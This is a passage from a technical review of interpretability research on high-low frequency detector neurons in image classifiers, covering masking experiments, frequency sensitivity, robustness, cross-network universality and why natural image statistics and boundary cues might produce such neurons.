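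S = average over positions of | a · ∂f/∂a |,

where a is the kernel's output and f is the response of the chosen neuron. Because the score multiplies activity by influence, it estimates how much f would change if the kernel were gone.

They tested 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several classifiers, including AlexNet and an Inception network, on 2,000 photographs. Keeping the kernels with the highest gradient-based scores preserved the neurons' responses better than keeping those with the largest weights. In AlexNet, one neuron in the third convolutional layer depended on 12,864 earlier kernels, but 13 of them were enough to produce responses highly correlated with the originals. The comparison covered kernels in all the earlier layers, whereas Schubert's group compared weights between two neighbouring layers, where size may be a better guide. The result is still a reason to check the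 ranking of mixed3b neurons with a score that includes activity. Pruning the network around mixed3b 345 would also show whether its connections from the frequency detectors are needed to preserve its responses.

The effects of removing neurons can be hard to interpret, because other neurons may compensate. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) describes a model of V1 simple cells with four channels, each tuned to a different band of spatial frequency. Removing any one channel hardly affected the model's performance. When only one channel remained, either of the two highest-frequency channels did about as well as all four together, while the two lowest did significantly worse. The higher-frequency channels also contained more filters, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers refitted the model after each removal, so the experiment shows that the remaining channels could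 replace the missing one, not that the original model didn't use it. Ablating neurons in a classifier without retraining would test more directly whether the classifier uses them.

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues studied how far into a network information about frequency changes persists. They collected the photographs that most strongly activated InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and mixed them with random ones. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to tell the two sets apart using the activity in different layers of another network, ResNet-18. The probes were most accurate in the intermediate layers and less accurate in the earliest and latest. Konz and colleagues suggest that later layers merge frequency changes into higher-level concepts, which fits the role of the boundary detectors.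 But they tested the probes on only 20 photographs, so each photograph shifts the accuracy by five percentage points. A successful probe also shows only that a layer contains the information, not that later layers use it.

### Masking one band at a time

The fifteen detectors are a small part of InceptionV1, and texture neurons can affect its classification without going through them. To find out which frequencies a whole classifier relies on, researchers alter the image and record whether the classification changes.

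Critical-band masking tests which spatial frequencies an observer needs to recognise an object. It adds noise confined to one band of frequencies, and if the noise makes the object hard to recognise, the observer needs that band. Harvey Fletcher invented the method to study hearing, and vision researchers later used it to study how people read letters. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) applied it to 14 people and 76 trained networks in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

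People and networks sorted the same 1,100 photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The photographs were grey, with their contrast cut to 20% so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. The noise came in four strengths and seven bands, each an octave wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per picture. For each band, the researchers found the strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to these thresholds on an octave scale, and took its width at half height as the bandwidth of the observer's "channel":

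B = 2σ√(ln 4),

where σ is the standard deviation of the curve in octaves.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and lay at about 28 to 56 cycles per picture, or one cycle every 8 to 4 pixels. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for a version of ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the human width, although the widest channel is almost six times as wide. Noise therefore disrupts the networks at many frequencies where people can ignore it. The human figure may be imprecise, because noise in octave-wide bands can't resolve a channel much narrower than an octave.

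Masking a band with noise also measures something slightly different from how much the network uses that band. The noise covers up detail in the band but also adds false detail, which a network may be worse than a person at ignoring. Removing the band from the image avoids this problem. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods give different results in people.

### Shape and texture

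The width of a network's channel is related to its shape bias. Researchers usually measure shape bias with cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The score is the fraction of these images that an observer classifies by shape. People scored 0.99, while most of the 76 networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variance in shape bias, and adding centre frequency and peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%. The networks also differed in architecture and training data, so this correlation doesn't establish that narrowing a network's channel would make it rely more on shape.

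A network with a low score may also still use shape, because a cue-conflict image only tests which of two normally agreeing cues has more influence on the output. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes a test that suppresses one kind of feature at a time and measures the effect on performance. It found no inherent texture bias in convolutional networks but a marked reliance on local shape. The suppression was imperfect, since removing texture left some low-level detail and removing shape left some shape cues.

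High frequencies can carry information about shape as well as texture. A sharp outline contains high frequencies, and mixed3b 345 receives signals from fine texture that help it locate an outline. A classifier can therefore use high-frequency content to recognise shape, and having neurons for fine texture in its early layers doesn't imply that it names objects by their texture.

### Sensitivity to a frequency and reliance on it

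Masking requires many trials at many noise strengths. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, calculate a classifier's sensitivity to every frequency directly from its gradients. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and let J = ∂L/∂x be its gradient with respect to the pixels. J shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the loss. The Fourier transform of J shows how a tiny change to each wave in the picture would affect it, because the transform merely rewrites the same picture in terms of waves. The sensitivity at frequency k is that frequency's share of the total power:

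Pₖ = Σ |F(J)(u, v)|² / P_total, summed over all waves (u, v) of frequency k.

P_total excludes the picture's average brightness. The group averaged the result over 1,000 pictures.

The gradient of a single linear filter is just the filter's weights, so it is the same for every picture. For the weights −1, 2, −1, the sensitivity at a frequency of f cycles per pixel is proportional to (2 − 2cos(2πf))². Among gratings with cycles 32, 8, 4 and 2 pixels wide, the finest therefore receives 16 / 20.3, or about 79%, of the power. In a deep network, the gradient differs from picture to picture, so it must be averaged over pictures.

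Classifiers trained on ImageNet were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Inception-V3 was more sensitive to low frequencies than other architectures, while a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high ones. Sensitivity also depended on the training data. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, were most sensitive to low ones. Training on a version of ImageNet designed to encourage shape bias shifted sensitivity towards lower frequencies.

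Lin, Gao and Sang's *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) seems to contradict the result for CIFAR-10. They found that classifiers use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images containing only frequencies up to a cutoff, or only those above it. The images are 32 pixels wide, and guessing would be right 10% of the time.

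| Cutoff (cycles per picture) | Accuracy with only frequencies up to the cutoff | Accuracy with only frequencies above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 82% |
| 8 | 32% | 41% |
| 12 | 82% | 16% |
| 16 | 91% | 11% |

Most of the useful information lay between 4 and 12 cycles. Frequencies above or below that range were almost useless by themselves. Part of each drop may also reflect how unfamiliar the filtered pictures looked, since the network had trained only on complete ones.

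The two findings are compatible. Krishnamachari and colleagues measured how strongly the loss responds when a small amount of a frequency is added. A frequency's contribution to recognition also depends on how much of it pictures contain and whether it helps to distinguish the classes. Suppose a simple linear classifier has a sensitivity of 10 to a frequency with an amplitude of 0.01, and a sensitivity of 1 to another with an amplitude of 1. The first contributes 0.1 to the output and the second contributes 1. Natural pictures contain little energy at high frequencies, so a classifier can be very sensitive to fine noise and still recognise objects mostly by coarser structure.

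Training can also change which frequencies a network relies on, without changing its architecture. Lin and colleagues combined the high frequencies of one picture with the low frequencies of a picture from another class, and labelled the result according to the high frequencies. A network of the same kind trained on these pictures scored 64% on ordinary pictures reduced to the frequencies above 12 cycles, up from 16%. On frequencies up to 12 cycles, its accuracy fell from 82% to chance. Krishnamachari and colleagues shifted reliance in the other direction by penalising sensitivity to middle and high frequencies during training. Their network scored 78% on CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to frequencies up to 5 cycles, compared with 19% for a normally trained one, but accuracy on complete pictures fell from 95% to 87%.

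### Does frequency reliance explain robustness?

Adversarial attacks are changes to a picture, often too small for people to notice, that cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. A program finds them by following the gradient of the loss, so their frequencies tend to match those the classifier is most sensitive to, as Krishnamachari and colleagues observed. Adversarial training, which includes such pictures in the training set, makes networks more robust. Subramanian and colleagues found that it also widened the networks' channels further, though one might expect it to make them more like the human channel if networks are vulnerable because they use the wrong frequencies. The team still suggested that narrowing a network's channel to match the human one might improve its robustness.

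In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether frequency reliance causes robustness. They began with neurally guided networks, which learn to classify pictures while matching activity recorded by brain scans in one area of the human visual cortex. Guidance from areas late in the visual pathway had made networks more robust than guidance from early areas. The researchers asked whether it did so by changing the frequencies the networks rely on.

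To measure how much each network relied on different frequencies, the group attacked it with changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel and calculated which frequencies the successful attacks contained. The more robust a network was, the more the attacks on it used the human channel, from 28 to 56 cycles per picture (rank correlation 0.98). Attacks on more robust networks also used frequencies below 3.5 cycles more (0.87) and those from 56 to 112 cycles less (−0.81). Taken alone, these correlations would strongly suggest that relying on the human channel explains robustness.

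The group then trained new networks to favour particular bands, without any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, it scrambled the phases of all frequencies outside the chosen band. For a wave with original phase φ and a random phase φᵣ, the new phase is

φ′ = angle of [ M·exp(iφ) + (1 − M)·exp(iφᵣ) ],

where M is 1 inside the band, 0 well outside it, and in between near its edges. The magnitude of every wave stays the same, so the pictures keep their energy at each frequency but lose the arrangement that makes outlines and textures recognisable. Only the chosen band still carries useful structure.

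Attacks on these networks confirmed that their reliance had shifted to the chosen bands, but robustness did not change as the correlations had suggested. Favouring the human channel made the networks less robust, and scrambling more of the training pictures reduced robustness further. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best, even though it shifted reliance much further than neural guidance had. Networks that favoured both bands were also less robust than normally trained ones. Scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness too, but less than scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles.

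Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations, not the main reason why guided networks are robust. The experiment used one architecture, ResNet-18, and 50 object classes. It tested Subramanian's suggestion only indirectly, because the group measured the frequencies of successful attacks and didn't repeat the masking experiment. The results therefore don't show whether the networks' channels became narrower. The experiment is also limited as evidence about high-low frequency detectors in particular, because the scrambled pictures biased each network as a whole without controlling the tuning of individual neurons. The group acknowledges that building such tuning into a network might have a different effect.

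### From single neurons to the whole classifier

The number of high-low frequency detectors in a network is a poor measure of how much the network relies on high frequencies, because a texture that is fine throughout may not excite them at all. The tuning curves of the HF-factor and the LF-factor stop at ten cycles per image, far below the human channel, so they don't show how noise in that channel would affect the detectors.

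The wiring suggests that noise can weaken boundary detection. Fine noise spread over a whole picture adds high frequencies to its smooth regions. If it makes both sides of a border look equally fine, the toy detector's output falls from 1.5 to 0, and a boundary neuron such as mixed3b 345 loses one of its cues. Some of the damage that noise does to a classifier could therefore come from missed boundaries as well as corrupted textures. The masking results can't separate these two causes because they record only the classifier's final answer.

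Researchers can alter frequencies inside a network as well as in the picture. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that filtering out the finest spatial variation in the internal visual signals of vision-language models selectively harmed one design on tasks that involve reading text. Researchers could run a comparable experiment on InceptionV1 by silencing the fifteen detectors, measuring the boundary neurons' responses and the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, and repeating the masking test. As a control, they could silence fifteen random neurons from mixed3a. If accuracy fell more without the detectors than in the control, that would show that the classifier depends on them. No loss would be harder to interpret, since edges and colour contrasts might compensate, or other neurons in mixed3a might carry the same information in combination.

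## Do other networks learn the same detectors?

The wiring described so far belongs to one network, InceptionV1. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," a claim it called universality and labelled speculative. If the strongest form of the claim is true, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If the claim is mostly false, they would have to study a few important networks one at a time, and little of what they learned about InceptionV1 would apply to the others.

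Olah's group called its own evidence "anecdotal" and set out what a proper demonstration would require. Researchers would have to describe a feature precisely, show that it forms in many networks, and show that the same pattern of weights produces it in each. Correlated activity isn't enough, because different features can respond to the same images. For example, detectors for fur texture and for dogs' bodies would often be active together.

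### Detectors in AlexNet, Inception and ResNet

*Zoom In* showed high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNetV2-50, a 50-layer network whose blocks add their output to their input. Ten months later, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* added examples from two successors of InceptionV1 and an analysis of the weights in three of the other networks.

| Network | Single neurons | Depth in the network | HF- and LF-factors |
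|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Fifteen in mixed3a | 33% | Found |
| AlexNet | Second convolutional layer | 29% | Found |
| InceptionV4 | Layer Mixed_5a | 33% | Not reported |
| ResNetV2-50 | Second block | 29% | Found |
| InceptionV3 | Not illustrated | Not reported | Found |
| VGG-19 | Illustrated in *Zoom In* | Not reported | Not reported |
| AlexNet trained on Places | Three candidates | Not reported | Not reported |

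According to Schubert's group, the exact orientations vary from network to network, but each family covers the full circle.

Depth here means the layer's position divided by the number of layers, so the close agreement depends partly on how many layers each network has and how they are counted. AlexNet's 29% corresponds to the second of seven layers, and a shift of one layer would have given 14% or 43%. InceptionV1's 33% counts each Inception module as one layer, which makes mixed3a the fourth of twelve. By the count that gives the network its 22 layers, mixed3a ends at the fifth, or 23%. The detectors do appear early but not in the first layer, which makes sense because a network has to measure texture before it can compare the texture in two places.

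The evidence is strongest for AlexNet, because Entezari and Bair had already independently found "blur-contrast boundary" units in its second convolutional layer, using patches of photographs instead of synthetic images. They too identified the units by eye, but two groups using different methods are unlikely to have made the same mistake about the same layer.

The AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, can be used to test whether the detectors depend on ImageNet. Schubert's group reports "candidate" detectors in this network for three directions of frequency change. This result is weaker than the others because three candidates do not make up a complete rotated family.

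### Why it matters that some networks lack the bottleneck

To check whether similar neurons also compute their responses in similar ways, Schubert's group factorised the detectors' incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, as it had done for InceptionV1. In each network, one factor's synthetic image showed fine texture and the other's showed coarse texture. The two factors' spatial weights were again nearly opposite.

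These results help to answer the doubt, mentioned earlier, that InceptionV1's bottleneck may have produced the two factors. In that network, the weight from neuron c to detector d at position p has the form

W(c, d, p) = Σ A(c, k) · B(k, d, p), summed over the channels k,

where A compresses the inputs and B holds the three-by-three patches. If all the detectors rely on the same few channels, they automatically share the same groups of input neurons.

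Without a bottleneck, the network stores a separate number for every combination of c, d and p. Training could therefore give each detector its own selection of inputs, or give an input one role on the left and an unrelated one on the right. The detectors still use one high-frequency group and one low-frequency group, so the bottleneck can't be causing this pattern.

The factorisation also has limits as evidence. Schubert's group extracted the two strongest factors in each network, so the method would have returned two factors in any case, but they need not have split cleanly into fine and coarse, with opposite spatial weights. The group also identified the factors in these networks from synthetic images, without the tuning curves it gave for InceptionV1. AlexNet's factors would be easy to check because they consist of first-layer filters, whose frequency preferences can be read from their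 weights.

### What a stronger test would need

The comparison covers only a handful of networks, three of them from the Inception family. All are convolutional networks trained on photographs. The researchers also chose the matches by appearance, showing each detector beside its most similar counterpart in InceptionV1. A search through hundreds of neurons for the best match will usually turn up something similar.

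A numerical criterion would remove some of this freedom. One candidate is the score D discussed above, which is 1 for a neuron that fires for one arrangement of fine and coarse texture but not for its mirror image. Researchers would also need to apply such a criterion to untrained networks, because neurons with random weights can meet it.

A count of detectors means little without knowing how many would appear by chance. If a neuron receives the signals of the toy HF and LF units from the left and right sides of its receptive field, through four random weights drawn from the same bell curve around zero, it has a 43% chance of firing for exactly one of the two arrangements, which gives D = 1. If it must also stay silent for uniform fine texture and for uniform coarse texture, the chance falls to 8%. In a layer of 256 neurons, that would be about 20 detectors, more than the fifteen in mixed3a.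 An untrained network would probably have fewer, because its early layers wouldn't separate fine from coarse texture as cleanly as the toy units do. A stricter criterion could also require a strong response and smooth tuning across orientations.

Training the same architecture several times from different random weights would show whether the detectors form every time and how much their number varies. Olah and colleagues mention that some low-level features formed repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, but give no counts.

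Schubert's group expects the detectors to form with most practical datasets, but acknowledges that a synthetic dataset might not produce them. One test would be to train a network on images whose texture is equally fine throughout. If the detectors still formed, that would suggest they depend more on the architecture than on the training data.

### Matching neurons automatically

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) replaces judgement by eye with a correlation. It covers eight networks, among them a classifier trained on labels, networks trained without labels, and programs that generate pictures. For neuron j in one network and neuron k in another, with responses a and b, it calculates

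r(j, k) = Σ (aⱼ − āⱼ)(bₖ − b̄ₖ) / √( Σ (aⱼ − āⱼ)² · Σ (bₖ − b̄ₖ)² ),

where the sums run over all pictures and positions, and āⱼ and b̄ₖ are the average responses. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches. With 1,600 generated pictures, the method typically found around 50 shared concepts. The examples include contours, shading, colours and parts of objects, but not changes of frequency.

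High-low frequency detectors could be missing from those examples even if they are universal. The method matches neurons through an image generator, so it misses features that only classifiers share. Olah's group also warned that a correlation can't fully establish that two neurons detect the same thing. A high-low frequency detector in one network might match a boundary detector in another, because both fire along the outline of a bird against a blurred background. Showing both neurons a pattern with high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other, but no object, would tell them apart.

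Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version of the method to vision transformers with roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Each neuron had to be the other's single best match across 50,000 generated pictures. The number of matches grew as

R = c · x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7,

where x is the number of neurons and c is a constant. With ten times as many neurons, two networks therefore share three to five times as many matched pairs, and the matched fraction falls to between a third and a half of its previous value. Untrained networks, tested with three random seeds, had very few matches and showed no steady growth. This is the kind of control that the work on frequency detectors lacks.

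Dravid and colleagues suggest that the fraction shrinks because a network gives the most useful features their own neurons and mixes the rest together in ways that differ between networks. If so, a large transformer could represent frequency changes without a dedicated neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found features without their own neurons even in a small network, so any search limited to single neurons is incomplete.

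In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by learning one set of 6,144 features for three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP and a classifier trained on ImageNet. The program encodes one network's activity as a few active features, then has to reconstruct all three networks' activity from those features. More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in each network. The shared features included colours, curves, textures and contrasts between foreground and background. However, Thasarathan and colleagues used only the final layers. In the convolutional networks, the detectors form about a third of the way through, and later layers may have merged their signal into other features.

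### Frequency transitions in a vision transformer

Some features in DINOv2 respond to changes in frequency. DINOv2 learns without labels, partly by producing consistent descriptions of different crops of the same picture. For *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, of which eight could be active for each patch. They then asked which features contribute most when a linear readout estimates how far away each part of a scene is.

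The group altered the pictures to remove some cues to depth and preserve others. It blurred away shadows, smoothed surfaces while keeping the outlines of objects, or filtered out coarse structure to emphasise perspective lines. The 100 features most relevant to depth formed three clusters based on their responses to these changes. One cluster depended on perspective and another on shadows. The third responded to "local frequency transitions", meaning abrupt changes in detail or texture, and the paper cites Schubert's work when describing this cluster.

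*Into the Rabbit Hull* provides the most direct evidence outside convolutional networks, from a network that wasn't trained to classify objects. But the features it describes are directions in the network's activity, most of them spread over many neurons. The paper doesn't report whether these features prefer fine texture on one particular side or come in rotated copies, so they might respond to a change in frequency regardless of which way it runs. Some of the depth features also responded to several cues at once.

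*DepthCues* (2024) found that DINOv2's features help with several cues that people use to judge depth, but not with texture gradients, the gradual change in a texture's appearance as a surface recedes. The two results are compatible because frequency transitions are abrupt, but features for these transitions don't amount to a general ability to read depth from texture. *Structuring Sparsity*, by Fel and colleagues, reported features for lighting and shadow in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, but none for frequency transitions.

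No one appears to have published a search for individual high-low frequency detectors in a vision transformer. Researchers could run one with the rotating two-sided patterns that Schubert's group used, recording the responses of every neuron and sparse-autoencoder feature in each layer. They would have to place the border between the two sides at several positions relative to the grid of patches, since a transformer may respond differently to a border inside a patch than to one between patches.

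### Frequency tuning and filter shape

Other studies of newer networks cover only sensitivity to frequency, which is one part of what the detectors need. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) measured how well whole networks detect faint Gabor patches and noise at different frequencies. Human sensitivity falls off at both low and high frequencies. None of the tested networks reproduced this pattern, although many were less sensitive at low frequencies. The responses of OpenCLIP, which matches pictures to text, and SAM-2, which outlines objects, varied erratically with frequency. These tests measured sensitivity to one frequency at a time, which a network could have without comparing the two sides of a border.

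Filter shapes recur much more widely. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) studied depthwise-separable networks, which split a convolution into two steps. The first applies a separate spatial filter to each channel, and the second mixes the channels at each position. The study compressed more than a million filters of each size to a single number per filter and looked for recurring shapes along that scale. Most were a bright centre with a dark surround, the reverse, a cross, or a derivative, which is positive on one side and negative on the other.

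These shapes accounted for 98% of the filters in one version of ConvNeXtV2, but only 57% in ConvMixer. When Babaiee and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 from two random seeds, each layer had a similar mix of shapes in both runs. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) reports that a reduced ConvNeXt restricted to eight idealised filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its filters freely.

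Random samples of filters from the ordinary convolutional networks in the comparison, including AlexNet and ResNet, showed no such order. This is consistent with the tidy factors that Schubert's group found in the same kinds of network, because those factors summarise the weights of a few selected neurons across many inputs. Such a pattern can be invisible in a random sample of single patches.

A derivative filter is the spatial part of a high-low frequency detector. On a channel that measures fine texture, it subtracts the amount of fine texture on one side from the amount on the other. If the mixing step then adds the output of the reversed filter on a coarse-texture channel, the result has the same form as the toy detector's weighted sum. But the same filter finds an ordinary edge when it is applied to a channel that measures brightness. Establishing that ConvNeXt contains high-low frequency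 detectors would therefore require knowing what each channel measures, which can't be determined from the shape of its filter.

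## Why does training produce these neurons without being told to?

ImageNet's labels name objects, such as hummingbirds and microphones. They don't record where fine texture stops, and training doesn't directly reward a classifier for finding out. AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNetV2-50 nevertheless all learned high-low frequency detectors. A full explanation has to cover why neurons become tuned to bands of spatial frequency, why some of them detect a change from one band to another, and why a network learns copies at many orientations. The proposed explanations each cover only part of this:

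| Explanation | Tuning to a frequency band | Detecting a change of frequency | Copies at many orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of natural images | Yes | No, in the one relevant test | Yes, for Gabor-like filters |
| Usefulness for finding boundaries | Indirectly | Yes, but untested | Yes, because boundaries run in all directions |
| Gradient descent and network design | Yes | Only the smooth layout of the weights | No |
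| Invariance to a group of transformations | Yes, under strict conditions | No | Partly |

### The frequencies in natural images

Natural images contain much stronger low frequencies than high ones. In 1987 David Field analysed photographs of natural scenes and found that the amplitude of a wave falls roughly in proportion to its frequency,

A(f) ≈ k/f,

where k depends on the picture's contrast. Doubling the frequency halves the amplitude and quarters the power, which is the square of the amplitude. But a picture also has more distinct waves at high frequencies, because waves of one frequency can run in many directions. Adding up the power from f to 2f gives

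∫ (k²/u²) · 2πu du = 2πk² · ln 2,

which doesn't depend on f. Every octave therefore holds about the same total power, and a set of filters that are each an octave wide would receive similar amounts of signal from fine detail and from coarse structure. This gives a network something to gain from neurons in both ranges.

The amplitude spectrum can't explain high-low frequency detectors, because it doesn't record where anything is. *Sparsely distributed contours dominate extra-striate responses to complex scenes* compares a natural scene with a copy whose phases are scrambled. The two have the same amplitude spectrum, but a small filter's responses to the natural scene are mostly close to zero, with a few very large ones, while its responses to the scrambled copy are more even. Scrambling spreads fine and coarse waves over the whole picture, so it also destroys any border between a detailed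 area and a smooth one.

### Learning filters without labels

Sparse coding is a method that exploits this uneven distribution. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in 1996 as an explanation of simple cells in the visual cortex. It describes each small patch of a picture as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ in amounts aᵢ, and looks for the patterns and amounts that minimise

E = Σ [ I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y) ]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ).

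The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch I. The second is a penalty on activity, where S(a) can be |a| and λ sets the penalty's weight. A program finds the best amounts for each patch, adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the average of E, and repeats. It must keep the patterns at a fixed size, because otherwise it could lower the penalty just by making the patterns larger and the amounts smaller.

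The penalty favours descriptions in which few patterns are active. Suppose two descriptions of a patch are equally accurate, one using a single pattern in the amount 1 and the other using two unrelated patterns of the same size in amounts of 0.71 each. The squares of the amounts add up to 1 in both cases, but the absolute values add up to 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. The best patterns are therefore rarely active but account for a lot of a patch when they are. E has no terms for orientation, frequency or the names of objects, yet Olshausen and Field found that the best patterns for natural images are small, oriented and limited to a band of frequencies, much like Gabor filters.

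Independent component analysis (ICA) reaches a similar result from a different starting point. It looks for linear filters whose outputs are as statistically independent of one another as possible, and in 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski showed that on natural scenes these are edge filters. Many versions of ICA search for filters whose outputs are far from a bell curve, as measured by the excess kurtosis

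K = E[y⁴] / E[y²]² − 3,

where y is a filter's output, with an average of zero, and E[·] is the average over patches. A bell curve has K = 0. An output that is 0 nine times out of ten and otherwise +1 or −1 has K = 0.1/0.01 − 3 = 7.

These results don't depend on one particular program. *Measuring Streetscape Complexity Based on the Statistics of Local Contrast* describes 255 filters that ICA learned from 100,000 patches of 100 scenes, with a Gabor function fitted to each filter. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* reports fairly similar filters from a different kind of unsupervised model, trained on patches 14 pixels wide.

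Classifiers also appear to learn from the same statistics. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer responses in three deep convolutional networks while they trained on ImageNet. The Gabor filters formed just as the networks began to focus on directions in which the data are far from a bell curve. This timing suggests that photographs would push a first layer towards Gabor filters whatever the labels were, but it doesn't prove that training a classifier amounts to ICA, which the paper proposes only as a simplified model.

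Image statistics also explain why such filters come in many orientations. Natural scenes contain edges at all angles, and a pattern for vertical edges accounts for little of a horizontal edge. If pictures were equally likely to appear at any rotation, a rotated copy of a good set of patterns would have the same average E. For real photographs, which have a preferred upright direction, the two averages are only approximately equal. According to *Emergence of Visual Saliency from Natural Scenes via Context-Mediated Probability Distributions Coding*, ICA learns filters that cover a range of positions, sizes, orientations and spatial frequencies.

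However, Gabor filters are only the inputs to a high-low frequency detector. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, took the method one stage further by applying ICA to the responses of simulated complex cells, tuned to several frequency bands, to natural images. The learned features added up activity from different frequency bands at the same place and orientation. A sharp edge contains many frequencies at once, so these features respond to edges more reliably than a cell tuned to one band. They did not detect changes in frequency, although this second stage would be a natural place for such detectors to appear if the statistics of natural images favoured them.

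A high-low frequency detector does the opposite, adding one band and subtracting the other at each position. Hyvärinen and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that image statistics alone don't explain the detectors. It isn't decisive, because their simulated cells preferred particular orientations, whereas the HF-factor and LF-factor in InceptionV1 respond to texture at any orientation. Repeating the analysis on the outputs of conv2d2 would be a closer test.

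### Why a change of frequency is evidence of a boundary

A classifier differs from these unsupervised methods in that its features have to affect its answers. During training, a program changes each weight w by

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · (∂a/∂w).

L is the loss, a is the response of the neuron that w feeds, and η is the step size. If no later layer uses the neuron's response, ∂L/∂a is zero and the labels have no effect on w. If a later neuron can use the response to reduce the loss, the gradient strengthens whatever tendency the neuron already has. Some neurons with random weights already respond slightly more to fine texture on one side than on the other. If this difference helps the network find the outlines of objects, training can make it clear.

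One reason it should help is that a camera focuses at a single distance. Points nearer or further away spread into small discs. For a simple lens, the diameter of the disc on the sensor is

c = A · (|d − d₀| / d) · F / (d₀ − F),

where A is the width of the lens opening, F the focal length, d₀ the distance in focus and d the distance of the point. Take a 50-millimetre lens with an opening of 25 millimetres, focused on a hummingbird one metre away. Leaves five metres away form discs about 1.05 millimetres wide. If the sensor is 36 millimetres wide and the picture is scaled down to 224 pixels, each disc covers about 6.5 pixels. For a feather five centimetres behind the focused distance, the disc covers only 0.4 pixels.

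Blur removes fine detail much more than coarse structure. Blur discs 6.5 pixels wide preserve about 95% of the contrast of a grating with cycles 32 pixels wide, but only about 13% when the cycles are 4 pixels wide. The leaves therefore lose their high frequencies while the feathers keep theirs. A surface that slopes away from the camera blurs gradually. An abrupt change in blur therefore suggests an abrupt change in distance, which usually occurs where one object ends in front of another.

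Differences in surface texture provide the same kind of evidence even when everything is in focus. A single surface is usually made of one material, so its texture is about equally fine throughout. Neighbouring objects are often made of different materials, such as a smooth mug in front of a brick wall. The same texture also looks finer from further away. If a heap of gravel two metres from the camera partly hides identical gravel four metres away, the spatial frequency in the picture doubles at the outline of the heap.

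Neither cue is conclusive, because frequency also changes within some objects, such as the MP3 player, and some boundaries have no frequency change. But a cue is useful if it is more common at boundaries than elsewhere. With invented numbers, suppose that 5% of positions in a picture lie on a boundary, and that a frequency change occurs at 40% of these positions and at 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a boundary at a position with a frequency change are

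(0.05 / 0.95) · (0.40 / 0.02) ≈ 1.05,

or a probability of about 51%, ten times the original 5%. Since outlines run in all directions and either side can be the finer one, the network also gains from having copies of the detector at many angles.

This explanation is the only one that directly accounts for the detection of frequency changes. It fits the wiring, because the detectors most strongly affect boundary detectors in the next layer. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* offers it as an interpretation, noting that photographers have a word, "bokeh", for the look of out-of-focus areas, and that blur can be a depth cue in virtual reality. The paper suggests that frequency detection may be another source of information that both natural and artificial vision systems use. This evidence doesn't show that the detectors formed because they help to find boundaries.

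The test suggested earlier, training a network on pictures whose texture is equally fine throughout, would remove the cue. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published. Researchers could use computer graphics to separate the cue's two sources, defocus and differences in surface texture, by rendering the same objects with and without each. If the detectors disappeared only when both sources were missing, either source would be enough to produce them. If the detectors formed even without frequency borders, their usefulness for finding boundaries could not be the reason they form.

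### Do the labels matter?

Experiments on the first layer are a reason for caution about explanations based on usefulness. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured which spatial frequencies the first layer as a whole responds to. They described each small patch of a training picture in terms of its principal components, a set of patterns that for natural images correspond closely to different spatial frequencies. The layer's sensitivity eᵢ to pattern uᵢ is given by

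eᵢ² = (1/K) · Σ (wₖ · uᵢ)², summed over the K filters wₖ.

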